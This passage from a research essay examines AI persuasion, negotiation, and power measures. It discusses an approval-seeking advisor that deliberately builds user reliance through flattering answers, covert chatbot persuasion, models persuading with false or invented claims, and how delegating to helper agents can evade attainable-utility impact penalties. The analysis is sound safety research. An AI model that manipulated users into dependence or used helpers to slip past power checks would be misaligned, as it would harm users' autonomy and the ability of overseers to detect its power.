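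Defenders of the knowledge view can reply that o3 did have a statistical model of its targets. Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 relies on associations between kinds of message and success. If most people respond well to a confident stream of facts, an agent that has learned this knows something true about people. Similarly, a doctor who knows that a drug works for 70 per cent of patients can treat someone successfully without knowing much about that person.

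This reply is reasonable, and it means the experiment can't refute the general claim that influence is knowledge. The results do count against the narrower claim that an agent needs an accurate model of the individual. But nobody measured what o3 had learned about people in general independently of its success. Without such a measurement, the reply makes the general claim unfalsifiable again.

The human targets may also have helped the persuaders. Unlike the bot, they could volunteer what they wanted, for example by asking which option would do most for the environment. Moore and colleagues found that persuaders asked human targets fewer questions than they asked the bot, but heard about as much from them. When a target volunteers this information, the hidden version becomes more like the shown one. But this can't be the full explanation, because if o3 had used what people told it to pick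 the right facts, those facts would have convinced the bot as well.

The 6 per cent result against the bot doesn't prove that o3 couldn't model other minds, either. Moore and colleagues mention other possible causes: weak multi-step planning, limited working memory and the bot's unnatural way of talking. The bot also relied on another language model, GPT-4o, to classify the messages it received, and GPT-4o sometimes missed a disclosure.

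OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, so these results are a poor guide to current models. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tested a later model, GPT-5, on the related skill of planning a series of actions that give other agents particular beliefs without conversation. GPT-5 completed about 80 per cent of the tasks and did better than human participants, though changes in context affected it more. This suggests that planning around other agents' beliefs is no longer a general weakness of language models. But the task differs from the game with the bot, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5 would ask the right questions when a target's values are hidden.

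### General and personal knowledge

A much larger study separates knowledge of an individual from knowledge of people in general. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues, and measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale compared with a control group.

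For some conversations, the researchers personalised the model by telling it the person's initial opinion and their stated reasons for it, or by training it on data that also included facts such as age, gender and party affiliation. On average, personalisation moved opinions by only 0.43 points more, and no version of it added more than 1 point.

Instructing a model to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to provide facts and evidence also made more claims. Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

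The researchers also trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. Choosing replies this way added 2.32 points for open-source models and about 0.6 for models from leading companies. Better predictions of how people respond therefore increase influence, even though personal details add little. This partly supports the statistical version of the knowledge view, but the predictions also used the conversation so far, so they weren't purely about people in general.

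The effect of personalisation may also be small because a model can learn a lot about someone from a few minutes of conversation, so a profile adds little to what it would learn anyway. A test with single messages would avoid this problem.

### What changes when only the means change

Hackenburg and colleagues instead changed the means of influence in their 2026 comparison of AI systems with expert persuaders. The systems lost their advantage over coached debaters when limited to roughly human length and speed. This limit reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The underlying models were the same, so their knowledge of politics and people should not have changed.

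The coaching tested whether influence is only a matter of knowing what to write. If it were, debaters who learned what the AI would write should have caught up with it. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 elite debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, see its instructions, and look up what it would have said at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which was not significant. However, eight hours is not long to learn a new style, and the debaters still had to type every word.

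Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers, were also less persuasive than the AI, by 5.9 points. When human persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions, they were no more persuasive than when they relied on facts. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, because the persuaders chose their own approach and may have chosen it to suit the person.

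The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from the number of claims it makes. Unrestricted systems made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while restricted ones made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. Writing that many claims requires knowledge of the subject and the ability to write quickly, but not much knowledge of the reader.

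The influence also faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

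### False statements and false beliefs

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that the training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. In the 2026 study, they found that the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, explaining 89 per cent of the differences between groups compared with 75 per cent.

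The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people in the conversations felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones.

These studies measured whether the models' statements were true, whereas the knowledge component is the accuracy of an agent's beliefs. The finding that false claims work about as well as true ones therefore doesn't show that influence doesn't need knowledge. Suppose the text agent writes to the technician that the pressure behind the valve is dangerously high, when it is normal. The agent may have read the sensor correctly and be lying, or it may have misread the sensor and be sincere. A fact-checker who sees only the message will mark it false in both cases, but the agent has a false belief about the pressure only if it misread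 the sensor.

Whether a message containing false claims is manipulation or an honest attempt at persuasion depends on whether the model had accurate information. To find out, researchers could ask the model about each false claim in a new conversation, where it has no one to persuade. If it rejects the claim, it probably had accurate information and didn't use it. If it repeats the claim, the error is more likely to come from inaccurate information about the world.

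A model can make up a detail to support its argument without holding any prior view on the matter, so some false claims may be neither lies nor settled mistakes. In one conversation that Moore and colleagues reproduce, o3 told a participant that reefs around ocean turbines would raise local biodiversity by at least 20 per cent. The game specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect the health of marine ecosystems.

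An agent's beliefs about a topic are different from its beliefs about its audience. It can be wrong about biodiversity and still be right that a figure of 20 per cent will impress people. Whether influence depends on an accurate model of people is a question about the agent's beliefs about its audience, and fact-checking its claims about turbines does not measure those beliefs.

### Bargaining between stronger and weaker agents

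Trade is a better setting for comparing agents, because the terms of a deal show who did better. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract. In one part of the experiment, they paired OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its weaker relative GPT-5-mini in both roles. The table shows the seller's share of the gain from the deal:

| Seller | Buyer is GPT-5.2 | Buyer is GPT-5-mini |
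|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62% | 65% |
| GPT-5-mini | 48% | 58% |

The stronger model, GPT-5.2, got better terms than GPT-5-mini as both seller and buyer, whichever model it faced. Liang and Xu attribute its advantage as a seller to holding out longer. Its deals with GPT-5-mini took an average of 2.46 rounds when it was the seller and 2.03 when it was the buyer. GPT-5-mini could have refused the same offers, so the two models had the same actions available. GPT-5.2 may have understood that refusing would get it better terms, or it may just be more inclined to refuse. The number of rounds doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

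Deals over real goods show a similar pattern. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 employees. In two of four parallel markets, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The median price was $12. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) likewise found that larger models in Alibaba's Qwen family got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

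Anthropic gave each person's agents the same interview answers to work from, so Opus had no advance information that Haiku lacked. In one case, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and several bidders pushed the price up to $65, while a Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and settled for $35. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference once the researchers allowed for the higher asking prices of the people who gave that instruction. People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage and rated their deals just as fair.

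A stronger model doesn't always win, however. When Liang and Xu paired the top models of different companies, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27 per cent of the gain as a seller, compared with 43 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 48 per cent for Google's Gemini-3-Pro. Gemini's opening offers claimed 82 to 92 per cent of the gain for itself.

Each agent's assigned patience mattered more than the choice of model. In the negotiations between the two GPT models, the buyer got about 67 per cent when the seller lost much more from delay, and about 26 per cent when the buyer did. Rubinstein's bargaining theorem predicts this direction, though the models' deals were closer to an even split than the theory implies. Both agents knew how patient the other was supposed to be, so better information can't explain the difference. In negotiations between identical models, the design explained only 15 per cent of the variation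 in shares, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that.

None of these experiments varied what one agent knew about the other's preferences. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, did. Their agents negotiated the sale of a car with ten terms, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Before some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked summary of what the other side cared about. They scored each result from 0, where an agent might as well walk away, to 1, its ideal deal:

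| Who knows the other side's preferences | Buyer's score | Seller's score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 |

A seller who knew what the buyer wanted did no better than one who didn't, and may have done worse. The seller's loss of 0.04 could be due to chance, but the buyer's gain of 0.07 is more than three times its standard error. The sellers' written reasoning often identified the buyer's priorities correctly, but they then tended to give the buyer what it wanted without asking for anything in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much the two sides cared about price.

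o3 persuaded people without much sign of having a model of its targets, whereas these agents had a good model of theirs but gained no influence from it. This result may be partly due to the choice of language model. Cosentino and colleagues used Qwen3-235B in their main experiments, and Liang and Xu also found a Qwen model to be unusually generous as a seller. But Cosentino and colleagues repeated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1, which is from another company.

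The knowledge view can account for these sellers only if bargaining skill counts as knowledge, but then the view no longer predicts that a more accurate model of other people brings more influence.

### An experiment to settle the question

Each of these experiments varied either what the agent knew about its targets or its means of influencing them. To settle the question, researchers would have to vary both independently in the same setting. They could recruit people to play technicians in a simulated plant, pay them for good decisions about the valve, and let an AI agent send each of them one message.

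Researchers would randomly give the agent no profile, an accurate profile of the technician, or an accurate profile of somebody else that it believes is the technician's. They would also randomize whether it could write 50 words or 300 and whether it could offer a payment, making twelve combinations. Before sending its message, the agent would have to estimate the probability that this technician will comply. Those estimates would measure how good its model of the technician is without using its success as evidence. They would also reflect the kind of general, statistical knowledge that o3 may have relied on.

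If influence is knowledge, agents given a profile of the person they are trying to influence should do best, and agents given someone else's profile should do worse than agents given none. Payments and longer messages should add little for agents whose estimates are equally accurate. If influence is capability, message length and money should matter and the profile should not. A third possibility is that a profile helps mostly when the agent has money to offer, because the agent then knows whom to pay and how much. Much of the effect would come from combining the two, as with the valve that needs both an unlocked wheel and a willing technician.

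The experiment would have to be larger than Moore and colleagues' experiments. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 17-point difference, such as 51 against 34 per cent, at the 5 per cent level of significance, researchers need about 130 games in each condition. Moore and colleagues had 43 and 44. To detect a 17-point difference in the effect of a profile between two means of influence, researchers would need about 260 games for each combination. With one person per game, the twelve combinations would take 3,120 people, less than half the number who took part in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 conversations.

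Limiting the agent to one message keeps it from learning about the technician along the way. Such learning would blur the difference between the profiles. The limit also prevents technicians from volunteering information. In a second stage, half the technicians could reply freely while the other half only answered direct questions. Comparing the two groups would show how much of the agent's influence depends on what people choose to tell it.

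## Whether power measures register delegation and growing reliance

An experiment in which an agent sends one message to one technician measures influence at a single moment. But an agent may also delegate a task to another agent that carries on without it, or advise the same person every day for a year. A correct calculation of the agent's power at the start could miss the power it holds through helpers or builds up later. The main question is whether the usual measures would register this power in a more complete model or exclude it by definition.

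### Attainable utility and the second agent

Attainable utility is how well an agent could pursue a set of test goals if it tried, whether or not it wants any of them. POWER, for example, averages attainable utility over a distribution of goals. In 2020, Alex Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli used the idea to discourage AI agents from causing side effects. Apart from a scaling factor, their penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is

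Σ<sub>*R*</sub> |*Q*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*,*a*) − *Q*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*,∅)|

Here *R* is a test goal and ∅ means doing nothing. *Q*<sub>*R*</sub>(*s*,*a*) is the value the agent can expect from taking action *a* and then pursuing *R* as well as possible. An agent that gained control of a whole plant could pursue many goals better than before, so it would receive a large penalty. The designers don't have to list every change people would object to. An agent that keeps its ability to pursue many arbitrary goals will often also keep its ability to pursue the right one.

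The formula measures the power of one particular agent. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected that a second agent with the same aim can gain power without changing what the first agent could attain. The measure then shows no increase, even though a much more powerful agent is now pursuing the first agent's aim.

Suppose researchers test the text agent on 100 goals, one of which is an open valve. Alone, it has a 10 per cent chance of attaining any one of them. Then a second agent arrives that can attain any of the goals 90 per cent of the time and doesn't get in the first agent's way:

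| Second agent | First agent's chance of an open valve | First agent's average over all 100 goals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Obeys the first agent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wants the valve open but takes no orders | 0.90 | 0.108 |

An obedient helper raises the average to 0.90 because the first agent can now achieve any goal by giving an order. An equally able helper that takes no orders makes only the shared goal easier, so the average rises by less than 0.01. If the researchers had left the valve out of the test goals, the average wouldn't rise at all with this second helper.

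Attainable utility therefore registers delegation as long as the first agent stays in control. As Armstrong pointed out, if one agent fully controls another, the second agent's actions are in effect the first agent's own. The measure doesn't register a helper that pursues the same aim but isn't under the first agent's control.

Armstrong also showed that the problem affects limits on gaining power more than limits on losing it. Two agents working together can do at least as much as the first can while the second follows its own plan. If the first agent has not become less able to pursue a goal, the pair has not either. But the pair may have become much more able even if the first agent has not, and safety researchers usually want to detect that increase.

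### Measures that don't refer to one agent

The result also depends on what we compare an action with. In *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Armstrong considers measures that compare each action with doing nothing for one step. If the first agent does nothing while a second agent works, its action is the same as the baseline, so the measured impact is zero whatever the second agent does.

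One alternative is to compare the world with how it would have been if the first agent had never acted. Armstrong argues that with this baseline, a helper makes no difference to a measure that isn't tied to any agent, such as a very long list of variables and their expected values. For example, an open valve would appear the same way on the list no matter who opened it.

This solution has a drawback for measuring power, because the list describes changes in the world and not abilities. A second agent that could open every valve in the plant but hasn't opened any may have changed very little. Its new ability would appear on the list only if somebody had included its access rights among the variables.

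In the discussion below Armstrong's post, one commenter suggested keeping attainable utility but looking several steps ahead and counting a test goal as attained no matter who attains it. A helper could then go undetected only by never attaining any of the test goals. Someone replied that this requires a general way to identify helpers, which may be impossible. The first commenter disagreed, arguing that designers would only need to recognise the state of the world before the helper existed.

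Armstrong used a rolling boulder to illustrate the difficulty of identifying helpers. It makes no sense to ask what the boulder could attain if it wanted something else. A machine with a fixed program is just as unable to change course, so it is hard to say why we should ask this about the machine.

### Turner's reply

Turner accepted that an agent's measured power could differ from its real power, and called this the main open problem for measures of impact. But Turner thought the difference came from design choices that researchers could change, and suggested using the agent's own goal as the test goal. An agent usually seeks power to pursue its own goal, and this measure rises whenever the agent becomes better able to pursue it.

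The suggestion works for the independent helper in the table. If the text agent's goal is an open valve, the helper raises what the agent can attain from 0.10 to 0.90, even though the helper takes no orders, because the agent only has to wait.

This works better for restraining an agent, because designers know what goal they gave it, than as a general measure of power, because it ignores the other 99 goals. It is also hard to apply to systems whose goals nobody wrote down. Turner has since added a warning against treating a reward function as a specification of a trained system's goals.

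Armstrong answered that the comparison with doing nothing is still a problem. Once the helper is at work, the valve has a 90 per cent chance of opening whether or not the text agent acts, so the difference is zero. More generally, an agent that can restrict its own future actions can change what it "could" attain, and therefore its measured power. Turner largely agreed, but expected this problem to be fixable, as earlier ones had been.

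Another commenter compared the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible for a vase their son broke, and suggested a robust measure would need similar rules. Turner replied that responsibility was a distraction. The table supports Turner on this point, since its numbers depend on whose abilities we count, not on who would be to blame. If we count what the two agents could attain when both pursue the same test goal, the score is 0.90 for every goal, whether or not the helper takes orders. But somebody then has to decide which agents to put in the group, which is the agent boundary problem again.

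### A system that can only advise

Reliance is a different problem because the number of agents stays the same while one of them gradually changes how it responds. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI system that can only give advice. AI safety researchers have long discussed "boxing" a system this way, on the grounds that people can always ignore what it says.

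Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them. A year later, the driver follows every turn and couldn't find the way alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and no single piece of advice did any harm.

The model has two equations. The first describes how the world changes:

*x*<sub>*t*+1</sub> ~ (1 − ε<sub>*t*</sub>) *T*<sub>0</sub>(·|*x*<sub>*t*</sub>) + ε<sub>*t*</sub> *D*(·|*x*<sub>*t*</sub>,*m*<sub>*t*</sub>)

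Here *x*<sub>*t*</sub> is the state of the world in round *t* and *m*<sub>*t*</sub> is the advisor's message. *T*<sub>0</sub> gives the probabilities of the next state if the person follows their default behaviour, and *D* gives them if the person does what the message directs. The influence coefficient, ε<sub>*t*</sub>, is the probability that the person does what the message directs in round *t* instead of following their default behaviour.

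The second equation describes how the influence coefficient changes:

ε<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − δ) ε<sub>*t*</sub> + η(*m*<sub>*t*</sub>)(1 − ε<sub>*t*</sub>)

The growth rate η(*m*<sub>*t*</sub>) sets how much the message builds reliance, and δ sets how fast reliance fades. Growth is proportional to 1 − ε<sub>*t*</sub>, so it slows as the person has less independence left to lose. If every message has a growth rate of 0.01 and nothing fades, the coefficient rises from 0 to about 0.10 after 10 rounds and 0.63 after 100. If reliance also fades at a rate of 0.01, the coefficient levels off at 0.5.

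### The person's power and the advisor's power

Oberman measures the two sides differently. The person's power is guaranteed power, meaning what they can secure whatever the advisor says. For a person with utility function *u*, it is

*W*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*,ε) = max<sub>π</sub> min<sub>σ</sub> *V*<sub>*u*</sub><sup>π,σ</sup>(*x*,ε)

The person chooses a policy π, the advisor chooses the messages σ that are worst for that policy, and *V* is the person's expected value. This resembles effectivity in coalition logic, but the result is an expected value rather than a yes or no. The calculation holds ε fixed, so it describes the person's position at one level of reliance.

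The advisor's power is how far it can move events from the person's default behaviour:

Dev(*x*,ε) = sup<sub>σ</sub> TV(*f*<sup>σ,ε</sup>, *f*<sup>*T*₀</sup>)

Each *f* describes how often the person ends up in each state and takes each action, with later rounds counting for less. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Oberman notes that this measure is close to political scientist Robert Dahl's 1957 definition of power as getting somebody to do what they would not otherwise do.

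Suppose a technician sets a valve once a day and always leaves it shut when working alone. If ε is 0.3 and the advisor recommends opening the valve, the chance that it opens rises from 0 to 0.3, so the advisor's power is 0.3. If a shut valve is worth 1 to the technician and an open one is worth 0, the technician can guarantee only 0.7 a day.

At ε = 0, the message term in the first equation disappears, so nothing the advisor says has any effect. At ε = 1, the default-behaviour term disappears and the message alone determines what the person does. The advisor then has the same power as an agent that acts directly, even though it still produces only text.

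A kind advisor would always recommend leaving the valve shut. The technician would then get the full value of 1 every day, but could still guarantee only 0.7, because the advisor could change its advice tomorrow. Oberman connects this choice to the philosopher Philip Pettit's view that people are unfree if somebody else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does.

### When building reliance pays

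Oberman then asks when an advisor that seeks approval would build reliance on purpose. In each round, the advisor can give the most helpful answer, which builds no reliance, or a more flattering and slightly less useful one, which does. The flattering answer lowers immediate approval by *c*. But each unit of reliance raises the person's approval by α, since people who defer to the advisor question its answers less.

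Suppose α is 1, *c* is 0.1 and the growth rate η is 0.01, and reliance doesn't fade. Starting from no reliance, one flattering answer lowers the advisor's payoff by 0.1 now and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. If the discount rate is γ, the extra approval is worth 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) in total. This offsets the loss exactly when γ is 10/11, or about 0.909. Only advisors more patient than this build reliance. Oberman's general formula for this threshold is *c*/(αη + *c*(1 − δ)).

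At a discount rate of 0.95, the extra approval is worth 0.19 if the relationship goes on indefinitely, which is more than the advisor gives up to build reliance. If the advisor's influence instead resets to zero at the end of each session, a flattering answer in the first round of a 15-round session can raise approval in only 14 later rounds. That extra approval is worth 0.097, which is less than the advisor gives up. In a 16-round session it is worth 0.102, which is enough to make flattery worthwhile.

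The difference between 15 and 16 rounds concerns whether the advisor has any incentive to build reliance, and the amount it would build at first is tiny. The rest of the table follows from the same formulas:

| Length of session | Reliance-building answers | Influence coefficient at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0 |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 0.01 |
| 100 rounds | 54 | 0.42 |
| No reset | 64 | 0.47 |

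In every row, the advisor stops building reliance once the loss from another flattering answer would exceed the gain. A more patient advisor stops later. At a discount rate of 0.99 with no reset, the coefficient reaches 0.90.

An examiner who tested this advisor on the first day would correctly find an influence coefficient of 0 and no power over the person, but could infer almost nothing from this about the hundredth day. Oberman proves that no bound based only on the coefficient at deployment can rule out a nearly total loss, because for any such bound there is an advisor patient enough to exceed it.

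Checking each message doesn't help either, because a message can build reliance while recommending what the person was already going to do, and so have no effect on that day's behaviour. Oberman does find that a fixed cap on the coefficient limits the loss of guaranteed power, but the general bound is loose. With a discount rate of 0.95, the bound is informative only for caps below 0.05.

A low cap also doesn't protect a person from changes that can't be undone. If an advisor with a coefficient of 0.05 recommends an irreversible mistake every day, the person has about an 8 per cent chance (0.95⁵⁰) of avoiding it for 50 days.

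### Whether POWER would register the growth

Oberman rejects POWER for this purpose because it requires a distribution over goals and counts good luck as power. An agent that gets high rewards whatever it does has high POWER. But POWER will still register growing reliance if the model we apply it to includes reliance in the state.

Suppose the advisor may have any goal for the valve, with random rewards as in the example with the obedient and defiant technicians. If reliance stays at 0, the valve stays shut and the advisor's POWER is 0.50, the average reward for a shut valve. If every message builds reliance at a rate of 0.01 without reducing the advisor's reward, its POWER on the first day is 0.53 at a discount rate of 0.95 and 0.58 at 0.99. The maximum is 0.67, which the advisor reaches if the technician always obeys it.

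For reliance, the error comes from modeling the influence coefficient as a constant. This is easier to correct than the problem with the second agent, which exists even when the model describes both agents perfectly. But correcting it requires a realistic growth rate, and Oberman's rate of 0.01 is only an illustration.

### What Oberman's model assumes

The most important simplification is that the person either follows the advice or acts as they would have without it. People can also use advice to form a new plan. A driver told to turn left may conclude that there is traffic ahead and take a third route. The technician may read that the gauge is rising, check it, and decide to call an engineer. This isn't reliance in Oberman's sense, although the message influenced what happened.

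Oberman shows that a person who can use the messages this way can guarantee at least as much as one who can't, so the model overstates that person's loss. At a coefficient of 0 or 1, both people can guarantee the same amount. It is an open question whether the guarantee falls steadily between those points for a person who reads and thinks about the advice.

The advisor must also be able to recommend anything the person might do. If it could only say "open the valve", more influence could work against an advisor that wanted the valve shut. The assumption is reasonable for a language model, which can also tell the person to carry on as they were.

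In the model, reliance depends on how each message cultivates it, not on whether the advice was good. Real people may trust an advisor less after receiving bad advice. Leaving out this effect suits a worst-case analysis but makes the model poor at forecasting. The model also gives each person a single influence coefficient, although a real person may follow an assistant's driving directions and ignore its medical advice.

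Two omissions make the danger look smaller. The default behaviour is assumed never to change, so the driver who has stopped practising can still find the way alone. The person's goals are also assumed to stay the same. If an assistant gradually altered what the technician wanted, the technician might do exactly as they wished and still end up where the assistant steered them.

### Counting the goals people can attain

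Oberman leaves the choice among several human-power metrics open and names one by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham as the closest to the guarantee. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose that AI systems should aim to increase people's power, which they measure by the number of goals each person could attain. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive the formula from a list of axioms. A person's power in bits is

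*I* = log₂ Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *C*(*g*)<sup>ζ</sup>

where *C*(*g*) is the probability that the person would attain goal *g* if they had it, with a discount for delay. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2, so that reliable control counts for more than chance. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power. Someone who has a 50 per cent chance of attaining each of four goals has 0 bits.

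The probabilities come from a model of how people behave. In the 2025 version, people act partly from habit, make mistakes and have beliefs about what others will do, including beliefs based on social norms. These beliefs can be wrong, so the AI system keeps a separate estimate of how others will behave. People also assume the worst about the AI system, within the limits of its commitments. The button that opens a valve may add nothing to the technician's power if nobody has labelled it. Labelling the button increases that power, as does reliably promising to respond to a command.

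This metric therefore gives an advisor credit for useful information, which Oberman's model has no way to represent. It also treats reliance on a good advisor differently. Suppose a technician can put a valve in any of four settings and follows an advisor half the time. With ζ at 2 and no discount for delay, the technician's power is as follows:

| Advisor | Chance of attaining each of the four settings | Power in bits |
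|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Always recommends what the technician wants | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 |
| Always recommends the first setting | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.81 |
| Always recommends a setting the technician doesn't want | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

Heitzig and Potham use the AI system's actual policy, so they would give the technician 2 bits with a helpful advisor, however much the technician relied on it. Oberman's worst case corresponds to the last row. As the technician's reliance on a helpful advisor grows from 0 to 0.5, the technician's power stays at 2 bits on Heitzig and Potham's measure but falls to zero on Oberman's. The first result is a forecast that depends on the advisor staying helpful, and the second shows how much power the technician could lose if it doesn't.

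Heitzig and Potham's metric could register some effects of reliance that Oberman omits. In their model, human behaviour can depend on the state of the world, which can include what a person has learned or forgotten. If the driver loses the ability to navigate, the metric can show a loss in any future where the assistant is unavailable. As with POWER, the modeller has to include the forgetting in the model.

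### Helping one person at another's expense

Even a good measure of the user's power leaves out the effects on everyone else. A manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few meeting rooms so the manager can meet anyone at any time, leaving the rest of the team hardly able to meet at all. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) call this bystander disempowerment in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*. They measure it as the total drop in a bystander's empowerment over an episode when a trained assistant replaces a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

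In the experiments, a user and a bystander move around a grid to reach goals, while an assistant trained to help only the user moves boxes that can block their way. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of randomly generated grids, depending on the conditions. This was a side effect, as the assistant had no aim concerning the bystander.

The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective, even in grids with the same layout, so the layout alone doesn't determine who loses power. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm. Yang and colleagues prove more generally that the bystander loses power overall if the assistant chooses actions that help the user and hurt the bystander often enough for those losses to outweigh any gains elsewhere.

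Yang et al. point out that a measure of which states remain possible can miss a loss of influence. Suppose a manager's colleague can get any of four meeting slots by asking for it. The colleague's choice determines the slot, which gives 2 bits of empowerment. If the manager's assistant takes over and assigns slots at random, all four are still possible, but asking makes no difference, so the colleague's empowerment is 0.

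The grids are much simpler than an office. The simulated bystanders never adapt to the assistant, while real colleagues would complain or book earlier. The size of the loss also depends on the reference assistant, just as the effect of an action depends on the default. But the result still shows that increasing one person's power doesn't guarantee more power for people in general.

Heitzig and Potham address this with a formula that combines everyone's power and gives more weight to people who have little. With the formula's inequality setting at 1, a user and a bystander with 2 bits each have a combined score of 1. If an assistant raises the user to 3 bits and lowers the bystander to 1, the score falls to 0.68, although the total is still 4 bits. An assistant trained on this score would have a reason to leave some of the meeting rooms free.

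### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Evidence about slow influence on real people is scarce, because most experiments on AI persuasion last for one conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot platform and studied 3,160 people who used it for everyday tasks. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned the participants to three groups for another eight weeks:

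- One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally.
- A second group used the unmodified chatbot.
- A third group also used the unmodified chatbot, and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert arguments moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a more sensitive scale that combined three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open conversation. The weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect.

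The chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone. After five weeks, basic income had come up in conversations with only a third of the covert group. The researchers then gave everyone economic news stories and suggested topics, but the share reached only 60 per cent. Even if the covert arguments affected only that 60 per cent, the effect on them would be about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

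An earlier test on the same platform suggests that the covert method can work when the topic is certain to come up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which secretly took a favourable view of it in half the cases. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

These results fit with what Tadepalli (2026) argued in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, a week before the experiment appeared: AI systems are extremely persuasive in studies, but there was no evidence of such persuasion outside them. An estimate of an AI system's influence based on a single assigned conversation can therefore be too high for everyday use, because it leaves out how rarely people would have that conversation if it weren't assigned.

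The experiment is only a partial test of Oberman's model, because a change of opinion isn't reliance. People can let an assistant plan every journey and meal without changing their minds about basic income, or change their minds after one conversation and never use the assistant again. The fundraising experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues came closer in measuring actual donations, but each person had only one conversation with the persuader.

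The covert chatbot was also instructed to argue about one policy, rather than to make people depend on it. In Oberman's model, reliance can grow through advice that changes neither opinions nor behaviour at the time. The experiment could therefore have found no persuasion even if participants had come to rely on the chatbot for other things.

Velez and colleagues found that average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the first four weeks. Such a rise might precede greater reliance, but there was no comparison group because every participant used the platform in that period. People can also trust an assistant more without following more of its recommendations.

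### Measuring helpers and reliance directly

Researchers could settle the question about delegation by building small simulated worlds in which they know every agent's options. For each test goal, they could calculate what a group of agents could attain if all its members pursued it. They could then add obedient and independent helpers and see which single-agent measures rise with the group's power. If some measure closely follows the group's power without a list of who counts as a helper, Turner's optimism was justified. If every successful measure needs such a list, Armstrong was right that the problem lies in the definition, and anyone reporting a power score for an AI agent will have to specify which other agents it includes.

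Measuring reliance requires an experiment with people in which the influence coefficient is the outcome. When someone faces a harmless choice between two equally good options, such as two routes of the same length, an assistant could occasionally recommend one at random. If 70 per cent of people take the first route when the assistant recommends it and 40 per cent take it when the assistant recommends the other, the influence coefficient is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. In Oberman's model, this works whatever people would have done by default, because the default cancels out in the subtraction.

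The researchers would repeat the test over several months. They would randomly assign some people to an assistant trained to maximise approval and others to one trained only for accuracy, and would also vary whether the assistant remembered earlier sessions. Participants would spend one day a month without the assistant so that the researchers could see whether they were losing the ability to manage alone. With as many participants as Velez and colleagues had, split into two equal groups, the researchers would have a better than 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 between the groups' coefficients, even if each person made only one choice.

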